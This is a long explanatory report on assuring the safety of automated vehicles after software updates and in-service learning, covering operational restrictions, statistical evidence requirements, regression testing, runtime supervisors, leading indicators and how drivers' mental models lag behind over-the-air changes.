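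The officer's case shows that a successful correction can easily be too narrow. A car can learn to obey every hand signal it sees without learning that an instruction still applies when the signal is out of view. A human driver told to wait would normally keep waiting if a lorry passed between her and the officer, because she would remember the instruction and know the officer was still there. To train a car to do the same, engineers need clips in which the signal disappears but the instruction still applies, and someone has to notice that the existing clips do not include such cases.

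### Restricting where the cars may drive

When Waymo had no software remedy, it could still shrink its operational design domain. The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all five areas where it had offered this, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept driving on ordinary streets and continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. An instruction to avoid freeways is a written rule that the route planner can follow exactly, so its effect is much easier to predict than that of a retrained network.

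Restricting service burdens the company and its passengers, whose journeys become slower. That may explain why Waymo accepted the restriction for freeways but refused to suspend service around schools in December 2025. A pause at school pick-up and drop-off times would have kept the taxis away from many school buses while engineers checked the fix. But it would also have removed the taxis when many people travel, and Waymo believed the fix had worked.

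Some restrictions also depend on the car or its operator recognising a condition, such as flooding. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed and then drove into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in response, and that all affected vehicles had this interim remedy by 20 April 2026. In May, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Unlike a freeway, which has a fixed place on the map, a flooded street can appear within minutes, before anyone has added it to the list of roads to avoid.

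A company's control over its vehicles also depends on who owns them. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can install a release, stop a service or bring every car back without asking anyone. A carmaker can remotely block a function in cars it has sold, but the owners paid for that function and may be using it on a motorway at the time. Tesla could lock a game with little risk, but switching off steering assistance in a bend could cause the crash that the company wants to prevent. Even an urgent withdrawal may therefore have to wait until the car has stopped.

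## Showing that a changed vehicle is still safe

A year of safe driving is evidence about the software the cars ran that year. When a release or a car's own learning changes that software, someone has to decide how much of the evidence still counts. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors often reuse either all of it or none of it. Reusing all of it can lead to overconfidence, and starting again takes an enormous amount of driving.

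### Why old evidence loses value

Retraining a network to fix one manoeuvre can alter others, a problem machine-learning engineers call "Change Anything Change Everything". Ullrich and colleagues conclude that even fine-tuning, in which developers retrain an existing network for a particular task, makes earlier proofs and validation of that network obsolete. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) therefore suggests that developers meet new requirements without modifying the learned model where they can.

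A change can improve most driving and still make a car more dangerous. Suppose the old version has one crash per million miles. The new version halves that rate on ordinary roads, but crashes in one out of ten encounters with a rare layout of roadworks, which a car meets on average once every 50,000 miles. That layout alone causes two crashes per million miles, so the total rises to 2.5. A car on a 10,000-mile test drive has an 82 per cent chance of never meeting the layout.

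### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how much driving a fresh start takes. Let $F$ be the probability of a death in any one mile, and $R = 1 - F$ the probability of a mile without one. If all miles are alike, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is $R^n$. For a confidence level $C$ of 95 per cent, $n$ must be large enough that a car with an unacceptable death rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without a death:

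$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $F$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $\ln R$ is almost exactly $-F$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.00$, $n$ is about 275 million miles, three times the average distance between deaths. The 95 per cent means that a car with a higher death rate than human drivers would fail this test at least 95 per cent of the time, not that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

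The table applies the calculation to a fleet assumed to drive 4 million miles a week and to one car that drives 10,000 miles a year.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for the fleet | Time for one car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 69 weeks | 27,500 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 1 week | 390 years |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 3 days | 160 years |

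If no test evidence carries over between versions, the fleet would need 69 weeks of driving for every release. A developer that releases an update every six weeks would collect only 24 million miles on each version, enough for 23 per cent confidence if nobody died. A car that modifies itself could not complete even a test based on ordinary crashes, because it would change again long before the test was over.

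These distances are minimums because they assume that no deaths, injuries or crashes happen. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must drive to show that they are 20 per cent safer than human drivers when some of these events happen. The distance is 11 billion miles for deaths and 65 million miles for reported crashes, which the fleet would drive in about 16 weeks. Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Using its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, this change would raise the 275 million miles by about 9 per cent, which hardly affects the conclusion.

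Companies can get more reliable crash statistics by combining data from several releases. In figures from early 2026, Waymo claimed that its vehicles had 35 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 92 per cent. That works out at about three crashes instead of 38. This is good evidence about the fleet as a whole, but three crashes are too few to show whether the latest release is safer than the one before.

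### Finding out what a change has broken

Developers don't have to repeat the whole safety assessment if they can show that a change leaves most of the driving as it was. They can begin by analysing what the change could affect. In a modular design, a new prediction module can change what planning and control do but not what perception detects, so engineers can concentrate their tests on planning and control. This assumes they know every way the new module's output affects the driving. Waymo's engineers evidently missed one such effect when new predictions made its cars pass stopped school buses. In an end-to-end design, the analysis may show only that any part of the driving could have changed.

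Another method is regression testing, which means rerunning old scenarios to find abilities that the new version has lost. Testers have to compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose the old version fails 50 out of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 40. The new version may have fixed 30 failures and introduced 20, one of which may involve a child on a crossing. This comparison is especially important for neural networks, because retraining can make them worse at tasks they previously handled well.

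Kuwajima and colleagues describe how PEGASUS, a German industry project, organised such scenarios. Experts first describe a scenario in words, such as a car cutting in on the motorway. Engineers then set its parameters, with ranges and probabilities, perhaps a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 40 km/h. Finally, software picks specific values from those ranges, such as 12 metres and 20 km/h, and runs the test. Testers run ordinary scenarios continuously in simulation and repeat the critical ones on a track.

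Regression testing works only if the collection includes the situations in which the new version is worse. If a version passes 3,000 scenarios, the formula above gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails fewer than one in 1,000, but only if the scenarios are a random sample of future driving, which a collection of past problems is not. Engineers may also have trained the new version on the same scenarios, and a fixed collection becomes less representative as traffic changes over the years.

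A car that retrains itself could in principle run regression tests while parked, before using the new parameters. But 10,000 scenarios of 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours to run in real time, so the car would need far fewer scenarios or a much faster computer.

Simulation can provide the distance that real driving can't. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated distance is 36 times the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. However, simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, and if it never generates a certain arrangement of cones, they provide no evidence about how the vehicle would handle it.

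An update makes a simulator harder to rely on, because developers check it against recordings from earlier versions of the vehicle. For example, a new version that drives closer to cyclists may get into situations where nobody has checked whether the simulated cyclists react like real ones. Ullrich and colleagues recommend a gradual return to real roads, during which developers correct both the simulation and the vehicle.

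### Carrying part of the earlier confidence forward

These methods give an assessor reason to believe, though not with certainty, that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine such a belief with miles driven. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possibility and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. Normally the assessor must state a complete set of starting probabilities, including many that nobody can justify. In their version, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and calculates the lowest confidence compatible with them.

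For a single version, suppose the developer aims for a death rate $\epsilon$ that is 100 times lower than the human rate $p$. Before road testing, the assessor is 90 per cent confident ($\theta = 0.9$) that the car meets this target. After $n$ miles without a death, the lowest justified confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

$$C = \frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

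Confidence reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock require. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.1$, the car needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock require.

For an update, the assessor adds a belief $\phi$, the confidence that Version B is no worse than Version A. If A has driven $n_A$ miles and B has driven $n_B$, all without a death, the lowest justified confidence in B is

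$$C = \frac{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\phi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

Here $p_l$ is the lowest death rate that any car could achieve. It is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. The formula has a weight for each of three possibilities: both versions meet the target, both are only about as safe as human drivers, or A is nearly perfect and B is only about as safe as human drivers. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the record so far if that possibility were true.

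With $\theta = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.99$, the three weights are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. After 69 million miles on A and none on B, they become 0.883, 0.047 and 0.010. The confidence in B is therefore 0.883 divided by the sum of the three, or 94 per cent. The safe miles on A have halved the weight of the case in which both versions are bad, but have not reduced the weight of the case in which only B is bad. The table shows how many miles B must then drive for the confidence in it to reach 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues give three of the results, and the one for 95 per cent follows from their formula.

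| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed on B | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 | None |
| 99 per cent | About 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 95 per cent | About 72 million | 18 weeks |
| 80 per cent | About 170 million | 43 weeks |

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in B could ignore A and would need only 69 million miles. Using the evidence from A does not reduce this distance at $\phi = 0.95$, and more than doubles it at 0.8. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two approaches start from different beliefs, because an assessor using the update formula has no direct confidence that B meets the target, only confidence that B is no worse than A.

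Stranger still, if A drives far enough without a death, the distance B must drive starts to increase, unless $\phi$ is exactly 1. This is because a longer record without a death better fits the possibility that A is nearly perfect and B is not.

The argument therefore depends on $\phi$, which no formula provides. A developer could estimate it from its own past releases. If one in 20 made something important worse, it would be hard to justify a value above 95 per cent for the next one. Impact analysis and regression tests might justify a higher figure, but a developer that wants to release has a motive to overestimate it.

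Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply a similar method to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. In their example, they assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. Completing 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replaces only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. They leave software updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to assess, because an assessor can look up weather statistics but has nothing comparable on how retraining changed a network.

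A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who worked on these methods, writes that strong claims remain hard to prove even when the reasoning allows for a change in the car. The developer can at least limit how many people are at risk while the evidence is weak. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a proposal called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small deployment must build a safe record before a larger one follows. This gives a staged release a statistical basis, but the first passengers still ride in a car that nobody has shown to be safe enough.

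### Proving every permitted setting safe

With in-service adaptation, the developer can't test each new version beforehand, because the car creates it while in service. But if the car adjusts only one or two numbers, the developer can prove in advance that every permitted value is safe.

Take a car that may choose any following gap between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration $a_f$. The following car reacts after $\rho$ seconds and brakes with deceleration $a_r$, which may be lower. If both start at speed $v$, the following car travels $v\rho + v^2/2a_r$ before it stops, and the car ahead travels $v^2/2a_f$. Dividing the difference by $v$ gives the shortest safe gap in seconds:

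$$g_{\min} = \rho + \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_r} - \frac{1}{a_f}\right)$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and decelerations of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the required gap at 100 km/h is 0.88 seconds. Any longer gap is also safe against this danger, and the required gap shrinks at lower speeds, so this single calculation covers the whole range of gaps at speeds up to 100 km/h.

The proof holds only under its assumptions about speed and braking. At 130 km/h the shortest safe gap is 1.05 seconds, so the developer would have to raise the minimum gap or keep the system off faster roads. If worn tyres reduce the car's braking to 5 metres per second squared, the shortest safe gap at 100 km/h is 1.34 seconds, and about a third of the permitted range of gaps is unsafe. The developer could require the car to measure its braking and raise the minimum gap accordingly, but the safety of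 the range would then depend on that measurement.

More parameters make the proof much harder, because values that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A strong steering correction may work well with a short delay but make the car oscillate with a long one. Engineers can check a fine grid of combinations for two parameters, but not for the roughly 30,000 that Fang and colleagues adapted in their experiment. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal safety proofs for such complex systems at this stage. Proofs over a permitted range are therefore much better suited to steering values and following gaps than to driving networks.

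### A fixed supervisor over a changing planner

If nobody can prove that a planner is safe, the car can check each plan the planner makes. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a module called the Supervisor to do this, both for frequently updated systems and for ones that keep learning in use. The Supervisor stays the same while the planner changes, and it is simple enough for engineers to approve by conventional methods. The safety standard ISO 26262 allows the planner to meet less strict requirements if the Supervisor meets the strictest ones.

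At every step, the planner produces two paths, one to drive next and an emergency path that ends at a standstill. The Supervisor checks both. If both pass, the car follows the first and stores the second. If either fails, the car follows the emergency path from the previous step, which has already passed. As long as the checks are correct, the car always has a safe way to stop, even if the planner has learned badly.

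The checks cover collisions with fixed objects and other road users, the car's real position, its mechanical limits, tyre grip and traffic rules. For grip, the Supervisor combines the braking or acceleration $a_x$ with the sideways acceleration and compares the result with the available friction $\mu$:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + (v^2\kappa)^2} \le \mu g$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 72 km/h has a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. On a dry road with $\mu = 0.9$, the limit is 8.8, so the path passes. If the plan also includes braking at 4 metres per second squared, the combined acceleration is 8.9 and the path fails.

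Stahl and colleagues tested the Supervisor on a planner for an autonomous racing car, using simulated scenarios and data from a real vehicle. They describe the example as simplified and incomplete. It assumes that perception provides correct data on objects and friction. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the Supervisor will accept a path through that pedestrian. If the software classifies a wet road as dry, the Supervisor will accept taking the bend at 72 km/h. A car that retrains its perception on the road could therefore undermine the Supervisor even if the Supervisor itself is unchanged.

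The list of checks can also be incomplete. Stahl and colleagues derive it by examining what could go wrong in each of the car's interactions with its surroundings, but they say this can't guarantee completeness. For example, a path past a stopped school bus may be free of collisions and within the limits of grip. The Supervisor rejects it only if someone has included the rule about school buses and perception has recognised the stop arm. The Supervisor also doesn't improve the planner. A planner that learns to produce many bad plans will cause many emergency stops, and stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous.

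An unchanged supervisor can become less effective when the planner changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the failures the safety system has to catch change as the learned part evolves. Suppose the old planner made 100 dangerous plans per million miles, and the supervisor caught 99. The new planner makes only 50, but they are of a less familiar kind, and the supervisor catches 45. The number of dangerous plans that get through has then risen from one to five per million miles, even though the planner makes fewer of them.

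Developers therefore have to keep testing a supervisor together with the planner, but the results are difficult to score. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) distinguishes needless interventions from missed dangers. If a supervisor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked. The paper describes an experiment in which Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) recorded simulated drives and replayed them with the supervisor switched on to see which accidents it prevented.

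Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical supervisor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two missed dangers and two false alarms. If the log records only "four failures", all four could have been missed dangers. They found that assessors who try to allow for this cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They suggest including the software version and the data the supervisor had at the time in each log entry. For a car that adapts, the log would also need the learned values.

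### Watching for danger before the crashes come

Tests before a change can miss problems, so developers also have to monitor the cars afterwards, and rules increasingly require it. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses and risky driving. These events are much more frequent than crashes and injuries, so they can reveal a difference between versions sooner. If the old version braked hard 400 times per million miles and the new one 300 times, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would record about 1,600 hard-braking events a week with the old version and 1,200 with the new one. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a difference that large.

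Fewer hard stops after an update are a sign of improved safety only if the car needed fewer, because a version that fails to detect pedestrians also brakes less. An update can change how an indicator such as hard braking relates to real danger, so developers have to check that relation again for new versions.

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented results in October 2026 on how well two leading indicators, distance headway and time to collision, identify crashes. Distance headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision is that distance divided by the speed at which the car is closing the gap, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. The data came from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary people's driving, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

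The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that an indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect indicator gives 1. Distance headway reached 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. One possible reason for the difference is that time to collision gives no warning when a car is dangerously close behind another but moving at the same speed.

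Both scores are good, but the indicators are useful for comparing fleets or releases, not for predicting individual crashes. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, and an indicator flags 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal stretches. It would then raise about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it flags. The data also come from human drivers. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds can follow more closely than a person at the same risk, so a threshold that suits people may be wrong for it.

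Europe has not yet put these ideas into practice. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational. Periodic technical inspections, held every year or two, are a reasonable way to find worn brakes, but they were not designed to assess driving software that may have changed several times since the last inspection. The EU-funded CERTAIN project is developing a system for continuous monitoring and reporting based on data from real driving. It has drawn up functional requirements with carmakers and approval authorities, and as of April 2026 was still preparing a report on governance and on how inspections could fit in.

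### When every car has learned something different

Fleet statistics work because cars with the same release are nearly interchangeable. If 1,000 of them drive 10,000 miles each, the developer has 10 million miles of evidence about one driving policy. But if each car has changed its own policy, the developer has only 10,000 miles of evidence about each one. The fleet average still shows how much harm the cars do overall, but it may be badly wrong for a particular car.

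Suppose 990 of the cars have one crash per million miles, and ten have learned something that makes them 20 times as dangerous. The fleet would have about 12 crashes a year on average instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each of the ten dangerous cars would crash only about once in five years, so its own record won't quickly show the problem either. With a frozen release, a fault that made every car 20 times as dangerous would be obvious, because it would cause about 200 crashes in the same year.

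The cars also change while the developer is collecting crash data. A crash in March is evidence about what the car had learned by then, but by June the car may have learned something else. Comparisons between cars are misleading too, because cars learn from different drivers on different roads. If cars with short following gaps crash more often, the cause may be the gap, the city traffic in which they learned it, or drivers who take over at bad moments.

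Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by grouping similar cars. If the only learned value is the following gap, they can sort the fleet into ten groups by gap and compare crashes or near misses in each group. Each car has to report its gap at the time of every event, and the developer has to account for where and when each group drives. Grouping becomes impossible when each car has changed thousands of network parameters, because every car may be different and nobody knows which differences matter. Cars that reset their networks after every scene avoid most of this problem.

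## What drivers know and do after the car has changed

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is part of the safety system. If the car drifts towards a barrier, she has to notice and steer back. How reliably she does this depends on what she expects the car to do, and she formed those expectations before its latest change.

### Watching where the system fails

A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a system behaves. For a driver, it covers what the system is for, what it can do, where it fails and what she still has to do herself. She doesn't need to know how the software works. After a few months she may know that her car steers well on the motorway but wanders at roadworks where two sets of lane markings overlap, so she grips the wheel at roadworks and relaxes elsewhere.

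This is a sensible way to use limited attention as long as the model is right. Manser, Campbell and colleagues warn in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust* that drivers who act on an inaccurate model can perform badly and make errors.

Drivers who are watching the road can still crash if they have the wrong expectations of the car. In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues (2018), 28 per cent of participants crashed into an object they were looking at, presumably because they expected the car to react. A gaze-monitoring camera would not have detected a problem. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes from simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture parts of the tracking condition but are not enough to infer tracing. A carmaker therefore can't tell whether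 a driver has understood an update just by monitoring her eyes and hands.

### Fewer errors by the car, more missed by the driver

A change can improve the system but make the driver and car perform worse together. Suppose a car meets 1,000 difficult situations, half at roadworks and half where traffic joins from slip roads. The old version gets 100 wrong, all at roadworks, where the driver watches closely and catches 98 per cent of errors. The new version gets 40 wrong, 20 of them at slip roads. The old version never failed there, so the driver has stopped watching closely and catches 70 per cent of those errors. The number of errors she misses therefore rises from 2 to about 6.

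| Place | Errors she catches | Old version: errors | Old version: missed | New version: errors | New version: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 98 per cent | 100 | 2 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Slip roads | 70 per cent | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 2 | 40 | 6.4 |

After the update, the system makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but the driver misses more than three times as many as before. She would have to catch 92 per cent of the errors at slip roads to bring the number she misses back to its earlier level. If she learned to watch slip roads as closely as roadworks, she would miss only 0.8 errors in total, and the update would be a large improvement.

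Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, propose a measure of this problem. Let $h_1$ be the old version and $h_2$ the new one, and let $A$ be 1 if a version takes the right action in situation $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The compatibility score is

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x,h_1(x))\,A(x,h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x,h_1(x))}$$

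This is the share of situations the old version handled correctly that the new version still handles correctly. In the example, the old version handled 900 situations correctly. If the new version's 20 errors at roadworks are all ones that the old version also made, it still handles 880 of those 900 correctly and scores 0.98. The score is high even though the update triples the errors the driver misses, because it counts every new error equally, whereas the danger depends on whether the driver is watching when the error happens. Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, which considers only the situations where a particular user trusts the system. It fits driving better, but a developer would have to know each driver's mental model to use it.

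They tested the effect on people by hiring workers online to play a game with an artificial assistant called Marvin. For each of 150 objects, Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". Players who accepted a correct recommendation gained 4 cents, and those who accepted a wrong one lost 16. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

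After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. In one group, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects where it had failed before, such as small blue squares. This compatible update improved the teams' results. In another group, the update introduced errors on objects where players had learned to trust Marvin. Those teams did worse than teams whose assistant had no update, even though their own assistant was more accurate. Their performance levelled off again after they had learned the new pattern of errors.

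The game shows the mechanism but not how large the effect is in cars. Players found out after every decision whether it had been right, so they could relearn quickly, and they lost only a few cents on each mistake. A driver may get no feedback until the car makes a dangerous error. But she can see the road and may notice an error she did not expect, which the players could not do.

Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. Successive driving releases are probably much more alike, because developers rarely start from so little data,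 but the slip-road example shows that even a score of 0.98 can be too low.

Developers can reduce the problem during training by adding a penalty for new errors:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary error, and $D$ is the same error counted only on examples that the old version got right. With $\lambda_c = 1$, a mistake on one of those examples counts twice. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. One variant trains the new version to imitate the old one, which also pushes it to copy the old one's mistakes. A carmaker could hardly justify keeping a known fault at roadworks just because drivers are used to it. It would make more sense to give extra weight to new errors in places where drivers have stopped watching.

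*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user. In one test, which treated each of six groups of records as a user, choosing the best method for each group improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7 per cent on average. The results varied widely, and some methods made the trade-off worse for some users. A carmaker that did this would have to send different software to different drivers, and would lose much of the evidence it gets from a uniform fleet.

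### Drivers after an over-the-air update

Few studies look at drivers after real or simulated updates. The most direct is Jimin Kim's dissertation, *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), which measured how well drivers understood an updated advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) and how confident they were in their understanding. Participants who had experienced a collision warning and intervention system were more confident but did not understand it better. For a system that helps to control the car, experience improved their understanding but not necessarily their confidence.

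A likely explanation is that a steering system acts all the time, so a driver can observe what it does, whereas a collision system may do nothing for months. After driving without incident following an update, she could feel she knows the collision system even though she has learned almost nothing about it.

Kim also found that features shared with the earlier system helped drivers understand the new one, while inconsistent information made the new system harder to understand. For example, if a green steering-wheel symbol used to mean that the car was steering and now means only that steering is available, an experienced driver may let go of the wheel too early. A new owner who has just read about the symbol might make fewer mistakes.

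Carmakers then have to decide which updates to explain to drivers. *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, by Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, represents the driver and the parts of the system as a network and calculates how strongly they are connected. The paper suggests that this could help identify updates that drivers need more education about. Toyota's summary of related research, published in the local newspaper the Cannon Courier, says that drivers don't necessarily need education about updates to functions that require nothing from them, such as automatic emergency braking. For other updates, it says, they may need a description of the system or of their own responsibility.

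Kim's result is a reason to be careful with that exception. A driver doesn't have to operate emergency braking, but if she believes an update has made it reliable, she may follow more closely or look away for longer. She may therefore need to know its limits.

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture of everyday use. The researchers analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants came mainly from online Tesla groups, and Tesla had selected FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so the participants were probably keener, and perhaps more careful, than ordinary owners.

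The researchers searched the transcripts for mentions of four safety functions. They checked whether each account matched Tesla's description of the function and how safe the driver felt. More than 80 per cent of the mentions of lane departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. The results for emergency braking and collision warnings were mixed. Some drivers said these functions had prevented collisions, while others reported that they braked for no reason or failed to react to debris. These percentages are shares of interview mentions, so they do not measure how often the functions work.

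One driver paid less attention to the car's position in its lane because FSD had proved good at keeping it there. Another used the freed attention to look further ahead for hazards, but said that driving without assistance now felt like starting again. Both responses are understandable, and looking further ahead may well be safer. But if a software release made lane keeping worse, both drivers could be slow to notice.

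Whenever participants described a function that had not worked as intended, they also felt negative about it, which suggests that people react to failures they notice. However, interviews cannot cover failures that drivers never noticed, which are the most worrying ones after a silent change. Interviews also cannot show how a particular release affected drivers' trust or glances, because that requires measuring the same drivers before and after the release. There also seems to be no reliable public figure for how many owners read release notes.

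### Gradual change or a dated release

No published experiment seems to compare a silent, gradual change directly with an announced release that leads to the same behaviour. A simple model suggests that how the two compare depends on how often the driver experiences the behaviour.

Suppose a car's following gap shrinks by 0.4 seconds, and after each trip the driver's expectation moves a fifth of the way towards the gap the car has just kept. If the car spreads the change over 40 trips, her expectation is never off by more than 0.05 seconds. If a release makes the whole change overnight, her expectation is off by 0.4 seconds on the first trip and by 0.13 seconds after five trips. A release also surprises many drivers at the same time, while in-service adaptation affects them on different days.

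In everyday driving, silent adaptation may surprise drivers less than an overnight change. But it can also gradually lead a driver to accept a gap that she would have rejected if the car had switched to it overnight, because a sudden change is easier to notice and object to.

Gradual change offers no such advantage in rare situations. If the driver meets an ambulance twice a year, the car may change a great deal between encounters without her seeing any of the intermediate steps. A release at least has a date, and a notice can warn her that her earlier experience no longer applies. When the car adapts silently, there may be nobody who knows enough about the change to write such a notice.

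Researchers could extend an existing study to test how drivers respond when their car's system changes. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues) followed users of adaptive cruise control for six months. The drivers completed six assessments of their mental models and then drove in a simulator, where some events may have exceeded what the system could handle. A new study could change the system after three months, gradually for some drivers and overnight for others, with and without a notice. Comparing how many errors each group catches would be more informative than asking drivers whether they liked the update.

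### What experience teaches

Drivers learn from the system's errors, and a bad system makes many. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, cite road tests in which five driver-assistance systems made an error about once every 8 miles (13 km). Lane keeping accounted for 73 per cent of the errors. At that rate, someone who drives 30 km a day would see about two errors daily. If new releases made errors 100 times rarer, the same driver would see one about every six weeks. The driver would have far less to correct, but would also get less practice and have less reason to expect an error.

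Other industries have this problem too. Calvert and colleagues report that operators of dynamic positioning systems, which automatically hold ships in place, described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

Most of the evidence suggests that drivers become less attentive over time. In a four-week field trial that Reagan and colleagues published in 2021, drivers of a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. These signs included taking both hands off the wheel and using a phone. Only about ten people drove the Volvo, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

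In 2023 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, published a study of 30 people who had never used vehicle automation, according to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*. eDriving's *Drivers grow comfortable with advanced driver technology* (2023) reports that drivers became more comfortable over time, sometimes too comfortable. Some drivers recognise this in themselves. The title of Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* quotes a driver who went on to admit using the system "too liberally", evidently despite knowing about the problem.

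In a proposition put forward for debate with the thesis, Suryana argues that a human operator keeps feeling responsible only while continuously perceiving the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a design update that makes the car smoother could weaken the driver's sense of responsibility even if her instructions stay the same. Developers would need to use alerts or the display to keep her attentive, since they could hardly make the car drive worse for that purpose.

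A driver who has stopped paying attention also needs time to return to driving. Calvert and colleagues give a range of 2 to 26 seconds for taking over from automation, taken from Eriksson and Stanton (2017). That paper, *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers travelled at a simulated 70 mph, and the system prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, in which the car would cover about 60 to 800 metres. Their times were longer and more varied when they were reading a newspaper.

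The upper figure does not show how long these drivers would take in an emergency, because nothing dangerous was happening to make them hurry. The experiment may also underestimate how hard it is to take over after driver assistance changes without the driver's knowledge, because the simulator prompted drivers to take over, whereas a driver whose car makes a new kind of error first has to notice it herself.

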